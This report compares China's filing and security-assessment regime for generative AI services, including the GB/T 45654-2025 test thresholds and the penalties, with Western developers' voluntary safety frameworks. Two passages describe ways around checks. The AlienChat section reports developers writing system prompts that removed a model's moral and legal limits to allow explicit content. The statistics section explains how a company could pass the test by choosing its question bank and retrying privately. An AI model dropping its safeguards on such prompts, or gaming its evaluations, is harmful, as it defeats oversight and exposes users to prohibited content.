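# Enforcing and Checking AI Safety Rules: Chinese State Standards and Western Developers' Own Policies

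## Two kinds of AI safety rule and who enforces them

China and the leading Western AI companies both have rules to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, but they enforce them very differently. In China, the state writes the rules. A company must pass a security assessment before it can offer the public a chatbot or an image generator, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), decides with its provincial offices whether the product may launch. The results stay confidential. In the West, the companies that build the most capable systems have written their own safety policies since 2023. They judge for themselves whether they have followed those policies, and they publish much of the record. In both cases, an outsider can have trouble telling whether a company kept a particular rule and what happens if it did not.

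### Models, services and deployments

An AI model is a program built around a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. A generative model produces new content, such as text, images, audio, video or computer code. Many of the best-known models are also general-purpose, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks.

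A generative AI service is the product through which people use such a model. One model can support many services. For example, its developer may run a chatbot on it and also sell other firms access through a programming interface. Chinese law treats both as services if they reach the public.

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether or not the users are customers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards, treats research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. China's rules apply only once a model is offered to the public, so they don't cover a company or university that develops a model and keeps it in-house. Western policies apply earlier. In its first policy, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counted misuse by its own employees among the risks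 of deployment and set conditions for training a model at all.

### China's Interim Measures

The main Chinese text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other national bodies, including the ministries of education and public security, issued it in July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The text doesn't define that phrase, but in practice it covers all public-facing AI services, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese register with a British one.

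A service must pass a security assessment, which consists of tests and document reviews, before it can get its filing (*beian*). One of the test measures is the qualified rate, the share of sampled outputs that contain none of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard. A completed filing receives a published number. Formally, filing only places information on record with the state, but Pi and colleagues classify the system as pre-market approval because a company that fails to complete the filing may be unable to launch. Applications that run on an already filed model have a lighter local procedure, called registration (*dengji*).

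Article 21 refers violations first to China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly or issue a rectification order, which requires it to correct the violation, usually by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Chinese officials also use regulatory talks (*yuetan*), to which they formally summon a company to tell it what to change. In campaign-style enforcement, they concentrate their efforts in short, centrally announced drives against chosen targets.

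### Western safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on severe risks. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a test version of its Preparedness Framework, and the version history in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* begins on 17 May 2024. The evaluation group METR lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of them is Chinese, but "Western" is a loose label for the group, which includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

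Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has one for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic commits to protecting such models with safeguards at least as strong as those it already runs, including filters for dangerous requests and controls against theft of the weights.

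Three kinds of document record whether a company does what its framework promises. A system card is the developer's own report on one model's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the overall risk from the developer's models, which Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months. A third-party compliance review is another organisation's assessment of whether the developer followed its own framework. Anthropic plans to commission one about once a year, limited to the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer does not judge whether the risk was acceptable. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, normally make the final decision on that.

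Developers often revise these documents. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra came near a critical threshold for hacking ability.

### Enforcement and external verifiability

This report treats the enforcement and external verifiability of safety rules as separate questions, though people often ask them as one. *Enforcement* is what happens to a company when it breaks a safety rule, and who decides that. *External verifiability* is how far someone outside both the company and the regulator can establish whether the company kept the rule.

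The Chinese state enforces its filing rules for large models, but outsiders can verify very little of the process. To file a model, a company hands over its keyword blocking lists, its data labelling rules, the question sets it used for testing and a report on its own security. If the paperwork or the tests fall short, the authorities can keep the product off the market. The public sees almost none of this. Pi and colleagues describe what the CAC releases as batches of Word files that give each algorithm's name, category, owner, application, purpose and filing number. Article 19 of the Interim Measures also requires everyone who takes part in an assessment to protect the commercial and state secrets they learn. A filing number shows that a service passed, but the public can't see how close it came to failing or how strictly officials applied the standard.

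A promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and later withdrew illustrates the reverse case. The company committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever their abilities exceeded what its safety procedures could handle. Version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anyone could see the change by comparing the old and new texts, and Williams and Freund did so in detail in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They also identified an escape clause that had made the commitment conditional from the start. But the policy gave no outside authority the power to block or penalise the change. The consequence was reputational, as Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments.

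The example is limited because Anthropic broke no rule when it amended the policy, which had always allowed amendments. Outsiders could verify that Anthropic had removed the promise, but not whether it would have kept the promise under pressure. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to actually pause.

Some rules are also easier for outsiders to check than others, even within one document. Anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish a risk report every six months. It is much harder to check a claim that a model's safeguards hold up against determined attackers or that the remaining risk is acceptable, so outsiders mostly depend on what the company chooses to report. Enforcement is a poor substitute for outside checking. If a regulator works in private and announces no penalties, observers cannot tell whether the rules are generally followed or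 neglected.

### Four questions for any safety rule

Judging a rule from outside requires knowing who wrote it, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and what outsiders can see. The table summarizes the answers for both systems, using Anthropic as the example where Western developers' policies differ.

| | Public generative AI service in China | Western safety framework |
|---|---|---|
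| Who wrote the rule? | The CAC and other state bodies | The developer; at Anthropic the board approves changes |
| Who checks it? | The company assesses itself, then the authorities review | The developer's own staff and executives; at Anthropic an outside body also reviews procedure |
| What follows a breach? | No launch, removal, a rectification order, suspension or fines; in extreme cases criminal liability | Whatever the developer decides, plus damage to its reputation, unless a law applies |
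| What can an outsider see? | A short public entry with a filing number | The framework and its changes, system cards, and risk reports with some passages removed |

The two systems are most alike on the second question, because each starts from evidence that the company itself produces. Chinese authorities then review that evidence, but Pi and colleagues consider it uncertain whether officials can fully verify such detailed submissions in practice. Williams and Freund say that in its new reports, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Officials therefore do not necessarily build every test in a "state assessment", and "self-enforcement" can include an outside reviewer. The systems differ more in who can act on a bad result. The CAC can block a service from launching against the company's will, whereas under a purely voluntary framework the developer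 decides whether to launch.

### The two systems cover different risks

Comparisons between the Chinese and Western rules are limited because the Chinese assessment mostly concerns the content that a public AI service produces, while the Western frameworks mostly concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people may be unable to correct.

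Article 4 of the Interim Measures shows the Chinese emphasis on controlling content. It requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property and privacy. Zou and Zhang, who study Chinese technology regulation, likewise read the measures as aimed at the risks of public-facing services, particularly the safety and security of information content.

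Anthropic drew almost the opposite boundary. In the 2023 policy, it limited catastrophic risk to disasters that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. To indicate the scale, it gave the examples of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left misinformation, bias and toxic language to other parts of its work. The other large developers have made similar choices. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new risks of "severe harm", including those from biological and chemical capabilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from models that speed up AI research or pursue goals their developers did not intend.

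The two kinds of rule overlap somewhat. Large-scale harmful manipulation would also worry a Chinese content regulator, and "national security" in Article 4 could be read broadly. Western companies also restrict ordinary harmful content, but through usage policies separate from their frameworks. Still, the two systems focus on very different risks. A Chinese filing number is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and a model below every threshold in a Western framework might produce a lot of text that Article 4 forbids. The systems can reasonably be compared on how firmly they enforce their rules and how much an outsider can check, but a claim about which one makes AI safer would need evidence about the same risk under both.

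### A contrast that has blurred since 2025

The contrast between Chinese state enforcement and Western self-enforcement is less accurate now than it was in 2024. Most risk management by AI developers is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues observed in February 2026, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements. California, New York and the European Union based new rules partly on the companies' own frameworks.

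Developers have responded by separating their voluntary policies from their legal compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with the California and EU requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own approach. Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers legal duties that go beyond it in separate documents. A company may therefore make similar safety promises in a policy that its board can rewrite and in a document that it wrote to satisfy a law. The consequences of breaking a promise depend on which document contains it.

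## How a Chinese AI service is tested and filed

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot first tests the model itself and writes up the results. It submits them to the internet regulator's office in its province, which runs its own tests and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC is satisfied too, it issues a filing number. Companies had completed this process for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's notice on filings in September and October (国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

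### Which services need a filing

Article 17 applies to nearly every public-facing service, but not to in-house use. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules, 解, 任 and 周 (2026) of the law firm Han Kun also treat news publishing, film production and artistic work as outside the Interim Measures.

Foreign companies are not exempt, and neither are models that run on a phone instead of in a data centre. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven on-phone services, including Apple Intelligence and services from Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung. An industry source quoted in the *Beijing News* article *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (陈, 张 and colleagues, 2026) cautioned that a filing doesn't mean the feature is already open to users.

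Since July 2026, providers of AI companions, products that offer sustained, human-like emotional interaction, have also had to send the provincial office a security assessment when they launch a product or change it significantly. They must also send one when the product reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

### Three procedures with similar names

Article 17 asks for two things, a security assessment and an algorithm filing under rules from 2022 that the CAC first wrote for recommendation algorithms. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, written in the month the Interim Measures took effect, treated these as the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products. The article doesn't mention a separate filing for large models. That procedure developed afterwards, and Pi and colleagues describe the result as a dual system that exists in fact.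 Companies now deal with three procedures:

| | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Algorithms that recommend, rank, search or generate content | Public generative AI services, unless they only call a filed model | Applications that call a filed model directly, for example through a programming interface |
| Who handles it | The CAC, through an online system | The provincial office, then the CAC | The local office |
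| What the company submits about safety | A self-assessment on a CAC template | A security assessment report, test questions and test accounts | Test questions and test accounts, but no security assessment report |
| What it receives | An algorithm filing number | A filing number | A launch number |

In the industry, a model's *beian* usually means the large-model filing, and "filing" has that meaning below unless otherwise noted.

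One product can need more than one kind of filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, give the example of a product whose generative model needs the large-model filing and whose search and ranking algorithms need algorithm filings. The division is less clear in practice, because generative AI services made up 67.3 percent of the 5,822 entries that Pi and colleagues counted in the algorithm register in November 2025.

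Under the 2022 rules, a provider has ten working days after starting a service to complete the algorithm filing, whereas the large-model filing comes before launch.

### From self-assessment to filing number

The clearest official description of the process comes from a city government. 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in Guangzhou, breaks the large-model filing into six steps:

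1. The company contacts the provincial internet office and gets the filing form.
2. It prepares its materials from the form and a list of assessment points.
3. It carries out its own assessment, writes the documents and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs a security test. If the service passes, the office sends the case to the CAC. If not, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
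6. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and does a technical review. It then issues a number or sends the company back to start the filing again.

Along with its safety documents, the company submits its user agreement and privacy policy. It also provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra moderation layer switched on and one with it off. Officials can then compare what the model produces with what a user would see, and check whether the chatbot looks safe only because a filter catches its bad answers.

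The guide does not give the number of questions in the official test, the pass mark or the source of the questions. Pi and colleagues found that large-model filing involves repeated offline consultations and testing with local CAC offices, which have no explicit legal basis in the filing process. Companies therefore learn some of what officials want by talking to them. Beijing's internet office offers applicants one-on-one guidance, and the average filing there now takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

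### What the national standard requires

The test criteria come from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. 国家标准化管理委员会 published the Chinese original, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to spreading false and harmful information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

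The requirements begin with the training data. A company must sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", meaning it contains one of the first 29 risks, the company may not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection, and it may not train on the data if the share exceeds the same limit. It must then filter the remaining data. To check the filtering, assessors draw at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and review them by hand. At least 96 percent must be clean. They also run software over at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

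For the model itself, the company builds a keyword library and three banks of test questions:

| Tool | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 terms | 200 for each "core values" risk, 100 for each form of discrimination | Weekly |
| Output test bank | 2,000 questions | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
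| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each topic, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health | Monthly |

Appendix B of the standard describes how to use the question banks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the output test bank and judge the model's answers by hand. They draw at least 1,000 again and judge the answers with software, such as keyword matching or a classification model. At least 90 percent of the answers must pass each time. For the refusal tests, assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss China at all.

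The qualified rate applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. That makes 90 percent a harder target than it sounds, since the finished product can block many of the remaining bad answers. But the rate is an average over all 31 risks, and the standard sets no minimum for any one of them. Suppose a company's question banks contain only the minimum number of questions on one form of discrimination, and its model fails them all. An average sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include 25 of these failures, and the standard allows 100 in total. The refusal test would include about 12 among its 300 questions, and the standard allows 15. The model could pass both tests with no protection against that risk, although an official who tried a few questions on the topic would probably notice.

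### What changed from the 2024 version

Before the national standard, companies followed TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024 from the same standards committee. An English text is available as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). TC260-003 had the same 31 risks, the same minimum sizes for the banks and the same pass marks, so the 2025 standard didn't set stricter requirements for model output. The new standard slightly simplified the procedure, because the older document called for separate 1,000-question tests with keywords and with a classification model.

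TC260-003 was more explicit about the paperwork. A company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and it had to mark each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". At least three responsible people had to sign an in-house report, namely the company's legal representative and the heads of the safety and legal parts of the assessment, though one person could sign in two of these roles. The report could conclude that the service met only some of the requirements, as long as the company explained the gaps. The new standard has no equivalent rules on signatures or overall conclusions.

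The 2025 text drops two other clauses. One required companies that build on another firm's foundation model to use only a filed one. The other required companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. This second clause was the part of the document closest in subject to Western safety frameworks, but it had no test or threshold, so removing it changed little in the assessment. The 2025 text also adds checks for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and a section on models that run on users' devices.

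### A "recommended" standard

The T in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, or "recommended"; mandatory national standards carry the prefix GB alone. Formally, then, a company may depart from GB/T 45654-2025. The 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent qualified rate are in the main text. The sample sizes, refusal thresholds, keyword library and question banks have an even weaker status because they are in Appendix B, which the standard labels as reference material. In TC260-003, the sample sizes and thresholds were in the main text.

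Companies have reason to follow the standard whatever its label, because a company that ignores it risks not getting a filing number. The binding rule, Article 17, gives no pass mark, so officials rely on the standard to judge whether an assessment is adequate. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing work, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto compliance benchmark for large models.

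The distinction matters to someone judging a company from outside. A model with a qualified rate of 89 percent falls short of the standard, but that alone doesn't show that its provider broke the law. A filing number also doesn't prove that the service met every clause, because officials can use their judgement in applying a recommended standard.

### How often would a substandard model pass?

Any test on a sample will sometimes pass a model that should fail. The size of that error follows from the sample size in Appendix B. Take a model whose true qualified rate is 88 percent, two points below the line, and test it on 1,000 random questions. It passes if at least 900 answers are acceptable. If each answer is independently acceptable with probability 0.88, the chance is

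P(pass) = Σ (from k = 900 to 1,000) C(1000, k) × 0.88^k × 0.12^(1000 − k) ≈ 0.027,

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are the acceptable ones. So the model passes about 2.7 percent of the time. If the company can make five independent attempts without changing the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0266)^5, or about 12.6 percent.

The same calculation for other models shows how sharply the test separates them:

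| True qualified rate | Passes one test | Passes at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.7% | 12.6% |
| 89% | 17% | 60% |
| 90% | 53% | 98% |
| 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A sample of 1,000 is therefore large enough to catch most models that are clearly below the threshold, though retries help those just under it. The full procedure is stricter than the table because the model must reach 90 percent in both the manual and the software test. If the two samples are independent and the model's true rate is 88 percent on each, its chance of passing both is about 0.07 percent per attempt, or 0.35 percent within five. If both tests use the same questions and give the same results, the table's figures apply.

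Chance is probably a smaller problem than the company's control over the question bank. In an average sample of 1,000, the 88 percent model gets 120 questions wrong. If the company replaces 20 of those with questions that the model handles well, the measured rate rises to 90 percent and the model has about an even chance of passing. This could happen without cheating, since two honest teams could easily write banks that differ by more than 2 percent in difficulty. The standard also doesn't require a company to report earlier failed runs, so it can test privately until it gets a good result. An official test with different questions would be the main protection against all of this.

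### How much rests on the company's own records

The standard is meant for companies, but it is also intended as a reference for regulators and outside assessors, who could in principle repeat every check in Appendix B. For some of these checks, assessors use the product directly. They ask the model questions, look for a complaints channel in the service, and turn off the use of their own inputs for training to see whether the setting works. They also interview the staff who monitor the service.

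For most of the other checks, the assessor reads the company's own documents. To verify compliance with the 5 percent limit on data sources, the assessor takes at least 10 percent of the company's sampling records and looks at the proportions recorded in them. To verify that the company looks for backdoors, the assessor reads its technical plan and detection records. These checks would do little to distinguish a careful company from one that only writes careful records.

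The guide from Guangzhou's Industry and Information Technology Bureau (广州市工业和信息化局) suggests that provincial officials are in a similar position. They can test the model's answers independently through the accounts and the programming interface. The guide lists information about the training data for the company to supply, but not the data itself. So the official review is stronger on what the model generates than on how the company built it.

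### Companies as drafters and subjects

Some of the companies that have to meet the standard also helped to write it. More than half of the 41 drafting organisations named in its preface are companies, including the AI model developers Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI. The phone maker OPPO is also listed. The standard has a new section on models that run on devices, and OPPO was one of the seven companies with an on-phone filing in July 2026. Tencent and ByteDance, which have the most entries in the algorithm register, don't appear under those names.

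It makes sense to involve developers because they know which tests are practical, and a regulator that drafts alone may set thresholds that nobody can measure. State bodies also took part. The first two names on the list are a state standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also contributed. Still, developers have an interest in a standard they can meet and in checks that rely on their own documents. The preface doesn't record who proposed which clause, so it doesn't show whether companies weakened the standard. The changes since 2024 are mixed evidence, with fewer automated tests of output but more checks on data and devices.

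### Can regulators verify what they receive?

Pi and colleagues doubt whether officials can fully verify such detailed submissions, and the number of filings helps in assessing that doubt. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 446 new filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748. The CAC's total for the end of October 2026 implies another 497 in ten months. Registrations more than doubled over the same ten months, from 435 to 955. In September and October, the CAC completed 133 filings, or more than two a day, each with its own report, keyword list and question bank.

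One provincial-level office also handles a large share of the first reviews, since Beijing accounts for 30 percent of the country's filed models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). These figures don't show that the reviews are superficial, because they don't cover the number of reviewers or how they work. A shorter average filing time could come from better preparation by companies as easily as from less scrutiny.

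Local governments also have reasons to want filings to succeed. Beijing publicises its first place in the national count, and Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. The CAC's second review may offset some of that pressure, since a provincial office can't issue the number for a large model alone. Yin and colleagues say the CAC tends to be more cautious with products that rely on foreign software services or overseas infrastructure.

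Keeping up with changes after filing may be even harder. Under the standard, a company that makes an important update to its model should organise another assessment itself. It must report changes to the filed information within ten working days. In the introduction to its translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. In September and October 2026, the CAC announced a change to one of more than a thousand existing filings. Many updates may not alter anything a company has to report, but the low number suggests that the original national review is seldom publicly revised when the model behind a service changes.

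## What happens when a Chinese service fails or skips the assessment

The consequences for a company depend on when the failure happens. A company whose model fails the assessment fixes the problem and applies again, usually without the public hearing about it. If a company launches without a filing, officials can order it to stop or have app stores remove its product. If a service breaks the rules after launch, officials usually issue a warning and order the company to fix the problem, though developers can go to prison if their service produces criminal content. In the published cases, small operators have received the harshest penalties.

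### Failing before launch

Under the filing procedure that Guangzhou describes, unsuccessful applications are sent back for another attempt, and there is no final refusal. The CAC announces only the services that pass, so outsiders can't tell a company that gave up after several attempts from one that never applied.

The best-known account of a failure comes from a July 2024 *Financial Times* article by Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu, which Language Log quotes in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the reporters that a special CAC team had audited the company in its own conference room. The company failed, for a reason the employee said "wasn't very clear". Its staff asked people at other companies what to change, and after what the employee called "a bit of guessing and adjusting", the company passed on its second attempt. The whole process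 took months.

Other people involved in the reviews said officials asked each model a batch of questions, many about President Xi Jinping and other politically sensitive subjects. A company that doesn't know which answers failed can't pass just by making its model refuse more often, because the tests also limit refusals. It has to guess which topics the model should discuss and what it may say about them.

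This is one anonymous employee's experience, and it predates the national standard. Companies now have a more settled text to work from, and Beijing's two-month average suggests that long waits have become less common there. But applicants still seem to need help. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of December 2025, describes a "cottage industry" of agencies that prepare companies for the official test.

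An agency with many clients can learn things a single applicant can't, such as which kinds of answer officials tend to reject. That should make failures rarer and quicker to resolve. It also makes a pass less informative, since a company may have trained its model for the expected questions without improving its behavior on others.

### Launching without a filing

Some of the clearest cases of companies skipping the assessment come from Chongqing, in southwest China. In 2024 the city's internet regulator named the Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites, for offering ChatGPT without a safety assessment. Officials summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to cut off access immediately, according to Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for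 illegal generative services, content violations* (2024) reports that four providers were penalised in the city in the first half of that year, three for offering generative AI illegally and one for spreading illegal content.

Lawyers had expected cases like the studio's. When the Interim Measures came out, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) warned in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* that officials could punish a Chinese company for building a non-compliant foreign service into its own product. The foreign provider is harder to punish. Article 20 instead requires the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which Duan and colleagues interpret to include blocking its website or app.

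Domestic products can also break the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* records ten enforcement cases that the CAC published as examples on 16 September 2025. In one, a company in Zhejiang province offered an app that swapped faces in photos and videos and animated still pictures. The company had not carried out the required security assessment or clearly labelled the output as synthetic, so the CAC ordered app stores to remove the app. The law firm Merits & Tree, in its newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2025), read the case as a warning that no company may skip the assessment. The CAC did not name the company, so users could not learn from the announcement which app had broken the rules.

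### App stores as gatekeepers

Officials can use app stores to stop a product even when its developer won't cooperate. App stores were already part of enforcement in July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, when about 100 ChatGPT-related apps disappeared from Apple's Chinese store. Since September 2025, China's labelling rules have required stores to ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and to check the developers' labelling materials. In November 2025, the CAC used warnings, rectification orders and removals against apps that had broken those rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

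Officials use other large platforms in a similar way. In 2025, Shanghai's regulator told companies including the social network Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and the shopping company PDD to remove unauthorised AI products and content. The regulator's targets included unregistered AI services, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

These checks can miss a service for months. AlienChat, a companion chatbot whose developers had skipped the assessment, went on sale in June 2023 and ran until April 2024. The Interim Measures were in force for the last eight of those months. Removing an app from a store mainly stops new downloads. People who already have the app may be able to keep using it unless officials or the developer shut down the service behind it, and a service that runs on a website doesn't need an app store.

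### Breaking a rule after launch

In the most prominent recent case, the CAC announced on 28 April 2026 that three products from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had failed to label AI-generated content effectively. They were the video editor CapCut, the character-chat app Maoxiang (also called Catbox) and the image and video generator Dreamina. According to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026), the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules.

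Local regulators summoned the operators, issued warnings and ordered them to correct the problem. They also imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel", according to Jiang's *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026). Jiang does not specify the penalties and mentions no company fine, suspension or removal from app stores.

A smaller company received similar treatment in December 2025. Regulators in Chongqing's Rongchang district found that an AI platform lacked the required security and moderation systems and that its chat function had produced prohibited material. They gave the operator a deadline to fix these problems and formally warned the staff responsible, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025).

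A missing assessment is not necessarily what gets a product removed, since the CAC's action in November 2025 included removals over labelling alone. The Zhejiang app, which had neither an assessment nor proper labels, was removed from app stores, whereas regulators told ByteDance to correct its labels. ByteDance's size, its willingness to fix the problem or the seriousness of the violations might explain this difference as well as the missing assessment does.

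### The legal penalties

Article 21 of the Interim Measures requires officials to apply existing laws first. Its own penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service. It also allows police penalties for public-order violations and prosecution for crimes.

The Measures themselves set no fines. The April 2023 draft included a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the CAC cut it from the final text (BNN Bloomberg 2023; Library of Congress 2023). The CAC also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model to keep it from producing the same illegal content again. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must still stop generating it, fix the cause through measures such as retraining, and report it to the authorities, but the article sets no deadline for the fix to work. Duan and colleagues saw these changes as part of a broader tolerance for immature technology,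 since the CAC had also replaced a duty to guarantee accurate output with a duty to take effective measures to improve it.

Other rules still allow fines. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, a company that fails to make a required algorithm filing can be liable for 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct this or the case is serious. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026, has much higher fines for companies that fail to stop or remove prohibited content:

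| Seriousness | Fine for the company | Fine for each responsible person | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | Optional, 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | None | Correction order, warning or public criticism |
| Refusal to correct, or a serious case | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan | Possible suspension, closure of the site or app, or loss of licences |
| Especially serious effects | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan | Suspension, closure or loss of licences |

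The amendment raised the maximum fine for a company twentyfold, from 500,000 yuan to 10 million. A company that neglects ordinary network-security duties faces lower fines of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, or 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or causes harm. The amended law also refers officials to general leniency rules, under which they can spare a first-time offender who quickly corrects a minor violation.

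The large fines are therefore a better fit for a chatbot that spreads banned content than for a company that has only skipped required paperwork. Even 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, would matter little to a company the size of ByteDance. Suspending a popular app could cost it far more. The CAC acted against ByteDance's three products almost four months after the higher fines took effect, but the reported measures were the milder kind.

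### When the content is criminal

The state can go much further, as the AlienChat case shows. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court sentenced one of the app's two developers to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. 刘 (2026) reported the final judgment that day in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. The Chinese press calls the case the country's first in which an AI service provider went to prison over pornography.

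The developers began work on AlienChat in May 2023 and connected it to foreign language models without a security assessment or registration. To get around the models' restrictions, they wrote system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. According to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026), one of these instructions permitted explicit sexual content and another removed the model's moral, ethical and legal limits. The developers reviewed the backgrounds of the app's characters but did not meaningfully review the conversations.

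Police arrested the two in April 2024 after a user's report. By then the app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected more than 3.63 million yuan in membership fees, according to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Investigators sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29 percent, as obscene. The obscene segments came from 141 of the 150 users. The draft's maximum fine of 100,000 yuan would have been less than 3 percent of the membership fees, so it would hardly have deterred a service like this one.

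The prosecution and the courts disagreed about what the crime was. The prosecution charged the developers with disseminating obscene material for profit. In September 2025 the district court convicted them of producing it instead, because their prompts had made the output possible. It relied partly on the Interim Measures, which make AI providers responsible as producers of online content. On appeal, the defence argued that users had actively steered the conversations and that private one-to-one chats did limited social harm. The district court had accepted that the chats lacked the features of dissemination, but the appeal court convicted the developers of both production and dissemination and left the sentences unchanged.

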